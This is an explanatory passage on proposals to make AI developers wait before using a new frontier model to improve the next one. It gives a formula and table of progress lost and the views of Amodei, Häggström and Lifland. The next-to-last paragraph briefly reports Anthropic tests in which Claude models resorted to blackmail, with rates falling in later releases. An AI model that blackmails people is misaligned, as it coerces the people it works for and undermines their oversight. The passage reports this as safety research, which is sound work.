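In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large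 and that developers can build it safely.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research $s$ times as fast as the old one did, a wait of $W$ days costs

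$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of progress.

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2× | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4× | 11 days | 45 days | 68 days |

The rule would therefore slow developers most when AI was speeding up research most, whereas a chip shortage would slow nearly every use of AI. Under Anthropic's version, safety researchers could also use the new model at once, because the rule bars it only from research meant to improve the capabilities of future models. Two weeks is enough time for seven 48-hour runs like those of Chen and colleagues. But the rule would be hard to enforce in borderline cases. For example, training a model to follow instructions better can make it both safer and more capable.

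In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without China winning.

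The disagreement is largely about what work remains. A wait of two or three months could be very useful if the main task is finding and fixing faults that tests can detect, but it would achieve little if researchers still lack a way to tell whether a highly capable system is safe. Anthropic's work on blackmail suggests that even a fault with a good test can take longer than 90 days to fix. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero that September, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which followed in November. Automated researchers might now do the same work faster.

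A developer that waits alone also gives up part of its lead. Several developers had models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview about four months after it appeared. If new models doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set the developer back 45 days per model, and three such waits would use up a four-month lead. A US law requiring the wait would remove this problem among American companies, but not between the United States and China.
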